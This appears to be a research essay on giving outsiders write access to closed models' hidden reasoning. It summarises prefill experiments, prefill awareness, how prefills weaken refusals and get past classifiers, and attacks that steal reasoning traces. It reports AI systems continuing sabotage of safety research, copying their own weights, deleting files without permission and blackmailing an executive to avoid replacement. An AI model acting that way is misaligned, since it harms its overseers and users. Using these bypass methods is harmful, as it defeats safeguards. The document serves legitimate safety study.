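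How much this says about real use is uncertain. The chance that a model sabotages research unaided is

P(starts) × P(continues | has started)

and the test estimates only the second factor, in a history that another model wrote. The first could be close to zero. The institute acknowledges that models may never meet such situations, and that it doesn't know whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to begin it. But companies do have several models work on the same project, and it would be useful to know whether one of them will correct or continue what another has done.

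Anthropic said it was disappointed by Mythos Preview's result but thought the weakness was fairly narrow. Because the institute had tested the model before release, it could compare two stages of training. The earlier version had continued the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases.

Anthropic's automated audits also use full-turn prefills to take a conversation somewhere it would rarely go by itself. In a related test of whether Mythos Preview follows Anthropic's published principles for it, a few of the worst transcripts showed the model continuing harmful output after a prefill when it should have refused. Anthropic also reports that it deliberately trained models to sabotage the company, and that its audit system, with a human reviewer, identified them. That is good evidence for the audits as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the prefills contributed.

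### Whether open-weight models can stand in

If researchers could do all this on models they download, closed developers would have little reason to grant write access. The studies so far fall into fairly clear groups based on who controlled the model.

| Study | Models | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | An in-house Anthropic model | Developer's own |
| Bogdan and colleagues | A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight |
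| Rager and colleagues | Tulu-3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and two reasoning models based on it; Claude 3.5 Haiku | Open-weight; public prefill for Claude |
| OpenAI and Apollo | o3, o4-mini | Closed, with special read access for Apollo |
| Ri and colleagues | Four models of 7 to 20 billion parameters | Open-weight |
| Cox and colleagues | Five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters | Open-weight |
| UK AI Security Institute | Four Claude models, two of them before release | Closed, through a partnership with Anthropic |
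| Anthropic's audits | Claude models | Developer's own |

The case for studying open-weight models instead of closed ones has become stronger as the open ones have improved. When a new ability appears in a closed model, researchers can wait until an open-weight model has it too, then study it there with full control.

The wait can be long, though, because researchers rarely experiment on the best open-weight model. None of the open-weight models in the table has more than 70 billion parameters, while the full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Resampling a long piece of reasoning thousands of times takes much less compute on a small model. Services that run large models for customers and let them write into the reasoning, as DeepSeek's does, could reduce this problem.

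For some research, open-weight models are better than a closed model with write access would be. The two experiments described here needed access to a model's internal activity, which permission to edit its text would not provide. Bogdan and colleagues traced which earlier sentences the model attended to. Cox and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal activity that predicted the answer before any reasoning, and shifted the activity along that direction. This could change the answer, and in one case the model then justified its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

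Findings about what can happen also apply reasonably well to other models. If apparent deliberation has no effect in four models from different developers, nobody should assume that it has an effect in a fifth. A single clear example can be enough to show that a way of interpreting a model's reasoning is unreliable.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on questions with hints added, and measured how often models that changed their answer because of a hint admitted this in their reasoning. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and a model's family and training method predicted it better than its size did. Earlier research had found a rate of 25 per cent for the closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lower than for any of the 12. Comparisons between studies are rough, since Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage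 points apart. Still, someone who had estimated Claude's rate from an open-weight model would probably have set it too high.

Model size may matter for other measures. Lanham and colleagues found that on most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning. If that trend continues, results from the small models in these studies would overstate how much the largest models' answers depend on it.

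Results from one model can be a poor guide to another, even when both come from the same company. Two Claude models that the UK institute tested together continued sabotage in 7 and 0 per cent of cases, and Mythos Preview's rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent during training. No experiment on Kimi or DeepSeek could have predicted those numbers. Researchers can therefore use open-weight models instead of closed ones to develop methods and learn how reasoning works in general, but not to judge whether a particular closed model is safe to release.

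### Questions that don't need outside write access

Answering a question about a particular closed model still doesn't always require an outsider to edit its reasoning. Reading the reasoning, prompting the model, or leaving the work to the developer could answer several of the questions above about as well.

| Question | Another way to answer it | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model admit that a hint changed its answer? | Ask with and without the hint, then read the reasoning | Anyone with read access |
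| Which subjects does it refuse to discuss? | Ask it, then test each subject | Any customer, though some subjects may stay hidden |
| Does reasoning improve its answers? | Compare answers with reasoning on and off | Any customer, if the developer allows the choice |
| Had it settled on an answer before it began to reason? | Predict the answer from its internal activity | The developer |
| Would it repeat a destructive action? | Resample from real transcripts | The developer |
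| Does it hide information in its wording? | Retrain it on paraphrased reasoning | The developer |

The question about hints shows how much researchers can learn just by reading the reasoning. In Young's study, a keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the visible answers. Customers who see only the answer would get a badly wrong impression, which reading the reasoning could correct without any editing.

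Internal activity can be more informative than an edit about whether a model has already decided on its answer. Ri and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the predictor distinguished them correctly 84 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The word the model had written at that point was almost useless for prediction. Cox and colleagues' predictor was least accurate on logical deduction, the task on which reasoning generally helped most, which suggests that the models were working out those answers as they wrote.

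Developers can run more realistic resampling tests than outsiders can. Anthropic took coding sessions in which its own staff were using Claude and a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session just before the action and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 choose what to do next. Both repeated a destructive action less than half the time, and Mythos Preview did so less often than Opus 4.6. But the gap between them depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic started from. Even with full write access, an outsider would have needed the company's private transcripts to run this test.

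Anthropic's test of hidden information also required more than write access, because it involved training the model. Lanham and colleagues had reworded the reasoning and checked whether the answers got worse. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead took the model from before its later training and trained one copy on reasoning from 9,000 maths problems and another on paraphrases of the same reasoning. The copies scored about the same, so any information that the paraphrasing removed had contributed little to the scores, at least in maths.

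Prompting is a weaker substitute for editing when researchers want to study the effect of one thought in the reasoning. A researcher could state in the prompt that the model isn't in a test, but the model might still reason as if it were, and mentioning tests could make that more likely. The edit to o3's reasoning changed what the model had apparently concluded without changing its instructions.

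Bogdan and colleagues showed that resampling can isolate a thought without anyone writing it, but this works only if the thought turns up often enough. If a model writes a certain remark in 1 per cent of continuations, collecting 100 examples takes about 10,000 runs, while a researcher who inserts the remark needs only 100. Write access is therefore most useful for rare thoughts, including the kind that safety researchers worry about most. Developers can insert such thoughts into their own models' reasoning, but outsiders who want to check the result on a closed model need the developer's permission to do the same.

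## Whether models notice edited reasoning, and what that does to results

An experiment with edited reasoning relies on the model treating the inserted text as its own. Prefill awareness is a model's ability to tell text inserted in its name from text it produced. A model that recognises the edit may ignore the text, or behave better because it suspects a test. The researcher would then mistake the model's reaction to the edit for the effect of the inserted text.

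Nothing in the reasoning text records who wrote it, so a model can only detect an edit from clues such as odd wording, unusual formatting or an opinion it wouldn't normally give. Researchers can therefore make edits harder to notice by inserting text that is closer to what the model would write itself.

### How Wang and colleagues tested for awareness

The most detailed test is a June 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. Four of its six authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers wanted to test models on harmless subjects, because a model that backs away from an inserted plan to take over the world may be refusing harmful content rather than noticing the edit.

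GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions about everyday choices, such as tea or coffee, and 1,527 remained after duplicates were removed. GPT-5 then rephrased each question seven ways. A question stayed in a model's test only if the model chose the same option all seven times, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on 652 questions.

One question asked whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters. Opus 4.5 normally chose indie games, so the team inserted text in favour of blockbusters in three ways:

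- **Reasoning:** the start of a passage of reasoning that leans towards blockbusters and stops mid-sentence
- **Answer:** about 25 words praising blockbusters, which also stop mid-sentence
- **Earlier turn:** a complete message choosing blockbusters, after which the user asks for one final answer

Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance separately. They counted a model as resisting if its final answer moved away from the inserted position. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether all its earlier text was its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They asked models with unedited text the same question. They also tried insertions that supported the option the model already preferred.

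### What Claude Opus 4.5 noticed

When the inserted reasoning opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6 per cent. This is the average of its success rates on edited and untouched text:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P("not me" | edited) + P("me" | untouched)]

Opus 4.5 caught about 35 per cent of the edits and accepted all the untouched text, for an average score of 67.6 per cent. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent.

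It resisted in 48.6 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues report how often it did one without the other, and the remaining shares follow from the totals:

| Opus 4.5 with edited reasoning | Moved away from the inserted position | Followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Said "not me" | about 24% | 11% |
| Said "me" | 25% | about 40% |

Opus 4.5 resisted about two-thirds of the edits it flagged and under 40 per cent of those it didn't. But in about half of the cases where it resisted, it had not flagged the edit. Across all eight models and all three kinds of insertion, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

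Detection and resistance also depend on different things. When another model reworded the insertions without changing the argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 flagged them rose nearly fivefold, while its resistance hardly changed. When the insertions argued against its preference, the odds of resistance were 32 times higher, but the odds of detection were only 1.7 times higher. Resistance is therefore poor evidence that a model has noticed an edit, since a model with a firm preference may return to it without noticing.

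Detection also depends heavily on how the model is asked. Under the strongest questioning, Opus 4.5 caught 95 per cent of the edits to its reasoning. In a separate comparison of wordings, its balanced accuracy rose from 72 to 96 per cent when it could reason before answering, and fell when the question didn't mention tampering.

These figures show what the model can do when told to look for edits. Most experiments don't tell it to look, so Wang and colleagues also had 14 models each continue 2,772 conversations without that instruction. Of these conversations, 2,376 contained a replaced message, but every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 per cent of its continuations. When asked to rate how suspicious a message was, however, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one about 80 per cent of the time. In an earlier post, *Prefill awareness*, some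 of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues) also found that the ability rarely surfaced unprompted, and they called it inconsistent and shallow.

### The best evidence comes from the wrong models

Wang and colleagues couldn't insert text into Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning, so they got these results by placing imitation reasoning in its visible answer, after a marker. In 97 per cent of its explanations for flagging these passages, Opus 4.5 cited an odd structure, mainly the marker, which it rarely produces for casual questions. An edit to its real hidden reasoning wouldn't contain this clue, so the study may overstate how often Opus 4.5 would notice one. It could also understate the rate if the model is better at spotting foreign text in its usual reasoning format.

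The marker can't fully explain detection, and style evidently mattered more than Opus 4.5's explanations suggested. In another test, the model writing the insertions first saw five of Opus 4.5's own responses and imitated them. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34 to 6 per cent, although the marker was still there. Imitation reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection rate from 89 to 4 per cent.

A model can also give a fluent but false explanation of what it was asked, which is another reason to distrust its account of its own input. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, altered the internal activity of six open-weight models so that, for example, a model asked for a haiku about a cellphone wrote about a quark. In the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, 99 per cent of the poems were about the wrong subject. When a warning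 named the right subject, one small model still usually wrote about the wrong one, and in 46 per cent of its reasoning texts it invented a story about the user, such as that they had changed their mind. Ou didn't edit any text, so the experiment can't show how often models notice text edits.

Researchers can edit real reasoning in open-weight models. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this with four large ones, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The team warned the models that their reasoning might have been changed, and changed it in half of the cases. The models' accuracy at detecting the changes was usually only modestly above 50 per cent, and often no better than guessing. This was true of most results on two of the three question sets even when the team had deleted the second half of the reasoning. In early trials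 without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

The models were about as good at detecting changes to other models' reasoning as to their own, so Napa and colleagues conclude that they were spotting oddities rather than recognising their own writing. When told that someone had inserted a step, the models could often find an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest, succeeding 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of the time on one question set. They found deleted or reworded steps only a few per cent of the time. In another test, they performed well below chance when the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning before it.

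These results offer little reassurance about closed models, because Claude models were far better at noticing edits than open-weight ones in Wang and colleagues' tests. When the team rewrote insertions in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 flagged 93 per cent of them, while the open-weight DeepSeek V3 flagged none of 2,076. Such extreme rewrites may draw a model into role-play, so the exact rates mean little, but the gap is very large.

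Napa and colleagues suspected that the leading closed models would be the best at detecting edits, but couldn't test them because their APIs don't allow prefilled reasoning. Such limits have weakened the research on whether access would be useful, because the evidence on real reasoning comes from models that seem relatively bad at noticing edits, and better detectors have been tested on imitations of reasoning instead.

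Even imitations are possible only where the API accepts a prefill. Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of model and provider, and only 23 reliably continued a sentence the team had started.

### Why the 88 per cent figure has no control

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models notice prefilled messages in misalignment-continuation evaluations, which measure whether a model continues a prefilled history of harmful actions. They used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent took actions such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights without permission. When asked afterwards whether it had written the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 88 per cent of cases.

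If Opus 4.5 avoids continuing the harm only because it recognises that the work isn't its own, a developer could overestimate how safely it would act after starting something harmful itself. But the 88 per cent figure doesn't show that it recognises this. A control would need transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had done something seriously harmful itself, which researchers have trouble getting models to produce.

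Without the control, nobody can calculate balanced accuracy. If Opus 4.5 accepted all its own harmful transcripts, it would score (88 + 100) / 2 = 94 per cent. If it disowned 88 per cent of them too, it would score (88 + 12) / 2 = 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The second possibility is realistic, because Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every transcript in a test on software tasks, including most of its own successful work.

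A task's success can also distort a model's answer about whether it wrote a transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. When shown a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini claimed it and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process."

The software that replayed the transcripts caused another problem by adding tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Researchers couldn't see the tags in the software's normal viewer, but they were visible to Opus 4.5, which sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Removing the tags shifted its answers on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points, but had a smaller effect in the opposite direction on software tasks.

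A model can also reject harmful insertions because of its values, without noticing that someone else wrote them. Continuation evaluations are meant to measure this kind of rejection. Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 more serious questions, including ones about ethics and whether it wanted more power. Its resistance to edited reasoning rose from 49 per cent on everyday questions to 87 per cent on these, while its balanced accuracy in detecting the edits fell from 67 to 53 per cent. It typically treated the inserted text as its own mistake or the question as a leading one.

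### Resampled edits work better than handwritten ones

An edit can also produce misleading results when the model doesn't suspect tampering, because the inserted sentence may not fit the reasoning around it. Macar and colleagues studied this in a scenario where an AI system reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The team inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, and ran a similar test on whistleblowing.

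They compared sentences written by hand, sentences from other models, sentences the same model had written in other contexts, and sentences resampled from the model at that point in its reasoning.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Share with no effect on the text around it (blackmail) |
|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% |

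The differences in the final decision were larger. Sentences from the first three sources usually had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing, while resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. A researcher who had used only handwritten sentences could have concluded that doubts don't affect the model's decision.

The sentences that the same model wrote in a different context matched its style but worked no better than handwritten ones. Fitting the preceding reasoning seems to matter more than sounding like the model. Imitating a model's style nearly eliminated detection in Wang and colleagues' test, but it may not be enough to make an edit affect the model as a naturally occurring thought would.

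Longer passages of reasoning can still influence a model's answer after researchers move them to another prompt. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They selected 40 reasoning texts that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then moved part of each text to a prompt with the same question and no hint. The more of the text they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The model didn't immediately correct the biased reasoning, perhaps because each passage was a coherent attempt at the same question.

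Because models often restate a deleted idea, Macar and colleagues also kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, they found that statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether four open-weight models chose blackmail, although a reader would naturally have taken them as the motive. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

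Resampling can't make a rare thought ordinary, though. Suppose a model would write a sentence with a certain meaning only a fraction s of the time, and a researcher keeps only sentences with that meaning. Each of those sentences is then 1/s times as likely to appear with the researcher's selection as without it. For an ideal detector that knew what the researcher wanted,

odds of an edit after reading = odds before reading × 1/s

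If s is 1 per cent and the detector initially puts the chance of an edit at 1 in 1,000, its estimate rises to about 9 per cent. If awkward wording multiplied the odds of an edit by another 100, the estimate would be about 91 per cent. Current models are much worse at detecting edits than this ideal detector, but the calculation shows that resampling removes clues in the wording while the thought itself remains unlikely. Resampling also takes a lot of computing, which Macar and colleagues call their method's main limitation.

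### Whether awareness weakens the case for write access

Write access is arguably worth less if the strongest models notice edits. Suppose an inserted thought increases harmful behaviour by 20 percentage points when the model doesn't notice it and has no effect when it does. A model that notices 35 per cent of the edits will show an average increase of 13 points, and one that notices 95 per cent will show only 1 point. A researcher testing the second model could then report that a dangerous thought is almost harmless. If newer models get better at noticing edits, this error will grow.

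But the 95 per cent rate came from questioning Opus 4.5 about an imitation of its reasoning. Nobody outside the developers knows how often a closed model notices an edit to its real hidden reasoning when no one asks, or whether noticing changes what it does. Imitating the model's style greatly reduced detection, so researchers may be able to keep any error from detection small.

Prefill awareness is also a reason to give outsiders write access, because developers and government evaluators already rely on prefills. Anthropic's audits use them, as did the UK institute's tests of whether Claude would continue sabotage. If a model does well in such a test, readers need to know whether it rejected the harmful action or recognised the prefill. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers track prefill awareness in their leading models.

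OpenAI has set a precedent with a related ability, which is how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues report in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* that the company said it would track this ability, starting with GPT-5.4. OpenAI was concerned that evaluations could overestimate a model's safety if the model learned to reshape its reasoning when monitored. Models are currently poor at controlling their reasoning, which may partly explain Napa and colleagues' weak results when they asked models to point out edits while still reasoning. A model could notice an edit but fail to follow the instruction to mention it.

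A developer could measure prefill awareness on its own and publish the result, but outside researchers couldn't check it without write access. A basic check would reveal little of the model's hidden reasoning, because the researcher would supply the inserted text, the developer could keep the unedited reasoning on its own server, and the model would output only "me" or "not me".

The second argument is stronger, at least for vetted researchers. A model's awareness of edits makes individual results less certain, but the most direct way to find out by how much is to run more experiments on real hidden reasoning. That awareness does weaken the case for a simple form of write access in which researchers type sentences into reasoning they can't see. They would be limited to handwritten edits, which had much less effect than resampled ones in Macar and colleagues' experiments.

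### How researchers can make the results more reliable

Wang and colleagues advise researchers to report detection and resistance separately and to make prefills more realistic in important tests. Researchers would need samples of a model's hidden reasoning to imitate its style, so they would need some read access too. To resample at a chosen point, they would have to read the candidate sentences or trust the developer to choose among them.

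Tests of whether a model recognises its own work need untouched transcripts, matched for task and success, as controls. Wang and colleagues also recommend inspecting the raw requests that reach the model, because the usual viewer didn't show the hidden tags that Opus 4.5 used as clues.

Researchers should record the model's behaviour before asking about tampering. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance, its resistance to opposing insertions rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on the kind of insertion. With a fabricated earlier turn, the warning also raised false alarms on the resistance measure from 1 to 12 per cent, because the model changed its position more often when nobody had inserted anything.

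A placebo edit can help separate the effect of the thought from the effect of inserting it. The researcher inserts a second sentence in the same way and at the same point, but chooses one whose meaning shouldn't affect the behaviour. If the behaviour changes anyway, the insertion itself is probably responsible. Wang and colleagues' insertions that favoured the model's existing preference served a similar purpose.

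Discarding every run in which the model flags the inserted text as not its own is riskier. In the test of edited reasoning, Opus 4.5 followed the inserted position in about 51 per cent of all runs, but in about 62 per cent of the runs it didn't flag (40 ÷ 65). The higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate, since disagreement with the inserted text may have prompted some of the flags. Reporting both figures would show readers how much the conclusion depends on discarding the flagged runs.

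## How much misuse and copying write access would add

People already misuse AI models without write access to hidden reasoning, and anyone can write whatever they like into the reasoning of an open-weight model. The relevant cost of giving someone write access to a closed model is therefore the harm it would add. For misuse, this is roughly

added harm = n × (p₁ − p₀) × h

where n is the number of people with access who mean harm, p₀ is the chance that one of them succeeds by existing means, p₁ is the chance with write access as well, and h is the average damage from a success. Research on prefill mostly measures something close to p₁, often on models with no safeguard except their own training. Copying and privacy need separate estimates, because they depend mainly on what people can read.

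### Why inserted text can weaken a refusal

Developers first train a language model to predict text of all kinds, then train it to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that in the models of the time, safety training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. Once a model has written "I can't help with that", it tends to complete the refusal. When the researchers made a model without safety training more likely to begin its answers with simple refusal phrases, that change alone made it about as safe as a model with the full training.

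The paper calls this "shallow safety alignment". Text inserted at the start of an answer replaces the tokens that safety training changed most, and the model continues from a point where that training has less influence. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes two defences that use the same fact, one that protects only the first two tokens of an answer and one that protects only the first five.

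A model can still recover from a bad start by turning to a refusal later. Let r be the chance that it refuses at the outset and t the chance that it turns back at each later paragraph. Then

P(k harmful paragraphs) = (1 − r) × (1 − t)ᵏ

Inserting the opening of an answer bypasses the model's initial refusal. Suppose the model initially refuses 99 per cent of the time and a harmful answer needs ten paragraphs. If the model never turns back once it has started, the insertion raises the chance of a complete answer from 1 to 100 per cent. If it turns back 30 per cent of the time at each paragraph, the chance rises only from 0.03 to about 3 per cent. Developers can try to make turning back more likely by training a model on answers that begin harmfully and end in a refusal.

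Developers can also check the model for harmful answers while it writes. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the longer an answer gets, the more clearly the model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless answers. The difference is clearest when the software inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn and examines the activity there. A developer could run this check on its own server, regardless of who wrote the opening words.

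*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow. It proposes training a model to write an assessment of the request, then a decision that controls the rest of the response. The effect of the training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. This should make the first words of the answer less important, but it depends on the model writing the assessment itself, so the protection might fail if a customer could write it instead.

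### Results for answers may not hold for reasoning

Reasoning models raise a similar problem because they may do much of their assessment of a request in the hidden text. Inserted reasoning could do more damage than an inserted answer if the model accepts its conclusion, but it could also do less because the model has more room to reconsider before it answers.

The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 usually resisted inserted reasoning on serious questions, but that reasoning was an imitation, and the questions were about the model's values, not requests for dangerous help. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, at the safety organisation FAR.AI, found that all the open-weight models they tested were vulnerable to prefilled text, although some large reasoning models resisted generic insertions better (*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of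 Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, 2026).

The position of an insertion may matter too. Ri and colleagues found that refusals are usually settled early in the reasoning, so changing the first line might affect a refusal more than changing a line near the end. But their models wrote the reasoning themselves, so the study did not test this prediction about edits.

### How well Claude models resist harmful prefills

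The most detailed figures for closed models come from Anthropic's safety reports. The June 2026 report covers one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is the public form, with classifiers that block requests in high-risk subjects or pass them to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5 has the same parameters but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners. The main prefill results are for Mythos 5 without classifiers, so they measure the model's own resistance.

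In this round of Anthropic's automated audit, two AI investigators each worked through about 1,450 scenarios per model, for a total of about 2,900 sessions per model. On harmful full-turn prefills, Mythos 5 did about as badly as Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier and less capable model, and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

These scores can't be turned into a value for p₁. Anthropic says their absolute level depends partly on the scenarios it chose, and that they are useful mainly for comparing models. The scores cover only complete visible messages, not unfinished ones or hidden reasoning.

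Newer models don't always resist prefill better than older ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but was slightly more susceptible to prefill. A better overall alignment score is therefore weak evidence of better resistance to prefill, including for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic in July called its most aligned model to date on the same kind of audit.

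Mythos 5 also did badly in the UK AI Security Institute's test of continued sabotage. When shown a history in which it had apparently begun to undermine safety research, the model actively continued in 14 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 1 per cent each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The institute had made its scenarios more realistic and rerun the older models in their released versions, so these rates aren't comparable with its earlier ones, which included 7 per cent for Mythos Preview.

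Some of these histories contained reasoning as well as actions, which makes this the closest published test to write access on a strong closed model. But it measured whether a model would continue sabotage, not whether it would help someone with misuse such as building a weapon. The institute was concerned that a model might continue misbehaviour it had begun by accident, or that one misbehaving copy might influence others through text they treat as their own. Anthropic did not consider the tendency to continue sabotage fully novel or actively dangerous.

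### What safety classifiers stop

With classifiers on, a harmful answer reaches the user only if the model complies and the classifiers miss it:

P(harmful answer gets out) = (1 − r) × m

where r is now the model's overall refusal rate and m is the share of harmful answers that the classifiers miss. In one Anthropic test, Mythos 5 refused about 90 per cent of malicious coding requests with no classifiers and no prefill, so about 10 per cent already succeeded. Suppose classifiers missed 5 per cent of the harmful answers. Then 0.5 per cent of requests would succeed, rising to 5 per cent if write access removed every refusal.

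This would be a tenfold increase, but if write access left the miss rate unchanged, the success rate could not exceed it. Write access might change the miss rate, though, because someone who controls part of a model's text can influence the form of an answer as well as whether the model gives one. A developer would have to measure both effects.

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers give some idea of how strong this layer is:

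- An automated attacker completed 5 per cent of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, against 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards.
- In a public competition on Opus 4.8 with similar classifiers, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks for single tasks and none that worked across most tasks.
- The UK institute got past Fable 5's safeguards on single questions within hours and on parts of longer tasks about two days later, but could not reliably complete the long tasks.

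The competition probably made the classifiers look stronger than they are, since its participants could not automate their attempts through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. The automated attacker could rewind. None of the published descriptions mentions partial-turn prefill or inserted reasoning. They show that skilled attackers have other methods, so p₀ is above zero, but they don't show how much write access would raise it.

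Anthropic also ran about 440 sessions designed to draw out misuse, with its production classifiers on, and found Fable 5 less open to misuse than Opus 4.8. In over half of the Fable sessions, the safeguards redirected at least one request to Opus 4.8. Some of the protection therefore came from Opus 4.8, which is less capable than Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's scores, better at resisting full-turn prefill. The written findings don't separate the effect of prefill from the effects of other methods.

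The classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying, and the development of leading AI models. In other areas, such as fraud, preventing misuse probably depends more on the model's own refusals, so write access might increase misuse by a larger factor, though most individual cases would cause far less harm than a biological weapon.

The results can be sorted by what the testers inserted and whether classifiers were on.

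| Evidence | Inserted text | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Research on shallow safety alignment | Opening of an answer | Not part of the test |
| Wang and colleagues, Opus 4.5 | Imitation reasoning in the visible answer | Not the subject of the test |
| Anthropic's prefill scores, Mythos 5 | Complete earlier messages | Off |
| UK institute's sabotage test, Mythos 5 | Earlier actions, sometimes with reasoning | Not stated |
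| Cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 | No prefill described | On |

No row in the table combines real hidden reasoning, harmful requests and active classifiers. A developer would need to test that combination before giving anyone write access to a public model.

### Whether writing amounts to reading

A developer could, in principle, let a researcher write the first lines of the reasoning and return only the answer, so that the researcher sees no hidden text except their own. But a model can be led to repeat reasoning that is in its context, so the researcher could still see the rest. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its preserved thinking system, which limits changes to the conversation around the reasoning.

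Hidden reasoning is at risk of being copied even without formal write access. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they had recovered hidden reasoning through the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that the attacks stopped working after they told the companies.

A developer should therefore assume that write access gives some read access until its own tests suggest otherwise. Read access supplies the full text every time, whereas a leak through write access may be partial, unreliable or easy to block. But much of the best research needs both permissions anyway.

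Letting people read the reasoning can also increase misuse. Panfilov and colleagues point out that developers train models to keep harmful information out of their answers but not necessarily out of their reasoning, partly because penalising the reasoning could make it less useful for monitoring. A harmless answer can therefore follow reasoning that contains dangerous details. A classifier that checks only the answer would miss those details, and anyone with access to the reasoning could read them.

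### How much researchers would add to copying

Reasoning is valuable to someone copying a model because it contains the steps towards an answer as well as the answer itself. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained a small open-weight model on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini for 10,000 prompts. The small model scored 68.4 per cent on a maths test when trained on answers alone, and 76.0 per cent when the training data also included approximate reconstructions of the hidden reasoning.

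The reconstructions came from answers and summaries that customers could already see, so hiding the full reasoning hadn't stopped copiers from getting some of its benefit. The real reasoning might help them more, but the experiment didn't measure how much.

Resampling one long piece of reasoning can take 20,000 runs, twice the number of prompts in the experiment. But these runs all continue the same problem, so they would make a poor training set. Full reasoning on 10,000 different questions would be much more useful to someone trying to copy the model. A limit on the number of runs could therefore block harmless research while allowing a smaller but more valuable collection to leave the company.

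Industrial copying, which can involve thousands of fake accounts, operates on a much larger scale than approved research would. If 5,000 accounts each collected 2,000 answers, they would gather 10 million. If 20 approved researchers each collected reasoning on 10,000 questions, they would gather 200,000 records, or 2 per cent of the copiers' total.

That comparison could still understate the risk, because the fake accounts would have mostly answers and summaries, while the researchers would have the real reasoning. If the researchers' records leaked, they might be more useful to copiers than their share suggests. But a few researchers whom the developer can identify would add little to copying as long as they kept their records safe. Opening write access to everyone would add much more, because the fake accounts would get it too.

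Writing into reasoning might also help developers detect copying. When Panfilov and colleagues started the reasoning of the open-weight Kimi K3 with a short passage from Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi's later reasoning and answers became more like Claude's, and a few answers were almost identical. This may mean that Kimi had learned from Claude's outputs, but the evidence is weak by itself because language models tend to continue in the style they are given, and the analysis was exploratory. A stronger test would start many models' reasoning with passages from several developers' models and compare the results.

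### Private data in reasoning

Hidden reasoning can contain passwords, addresses and other details that the user or the model's software supplied. Panfilov and colleagues examined 315,320 pieces of reasoning from 6,708 sessions that people had posted online. An AI judge found private information in 0.3 per cent of the pieces but in 4.9 per cent of the sessions, because a long session gives a model many chances to repeat something sensitive.

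The real users' sessions contained 62 distinct API keys, which let a program use a paid service, along with 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Of 704 private items in the reasoning from these sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's stored memory of the user, and others may have remained in the reasoning after the user deleted them from the visible text. Sensitive details repeatedly ended up in the reasoning when users asked the model to clean up a session, because it listed them while working out what to remove.

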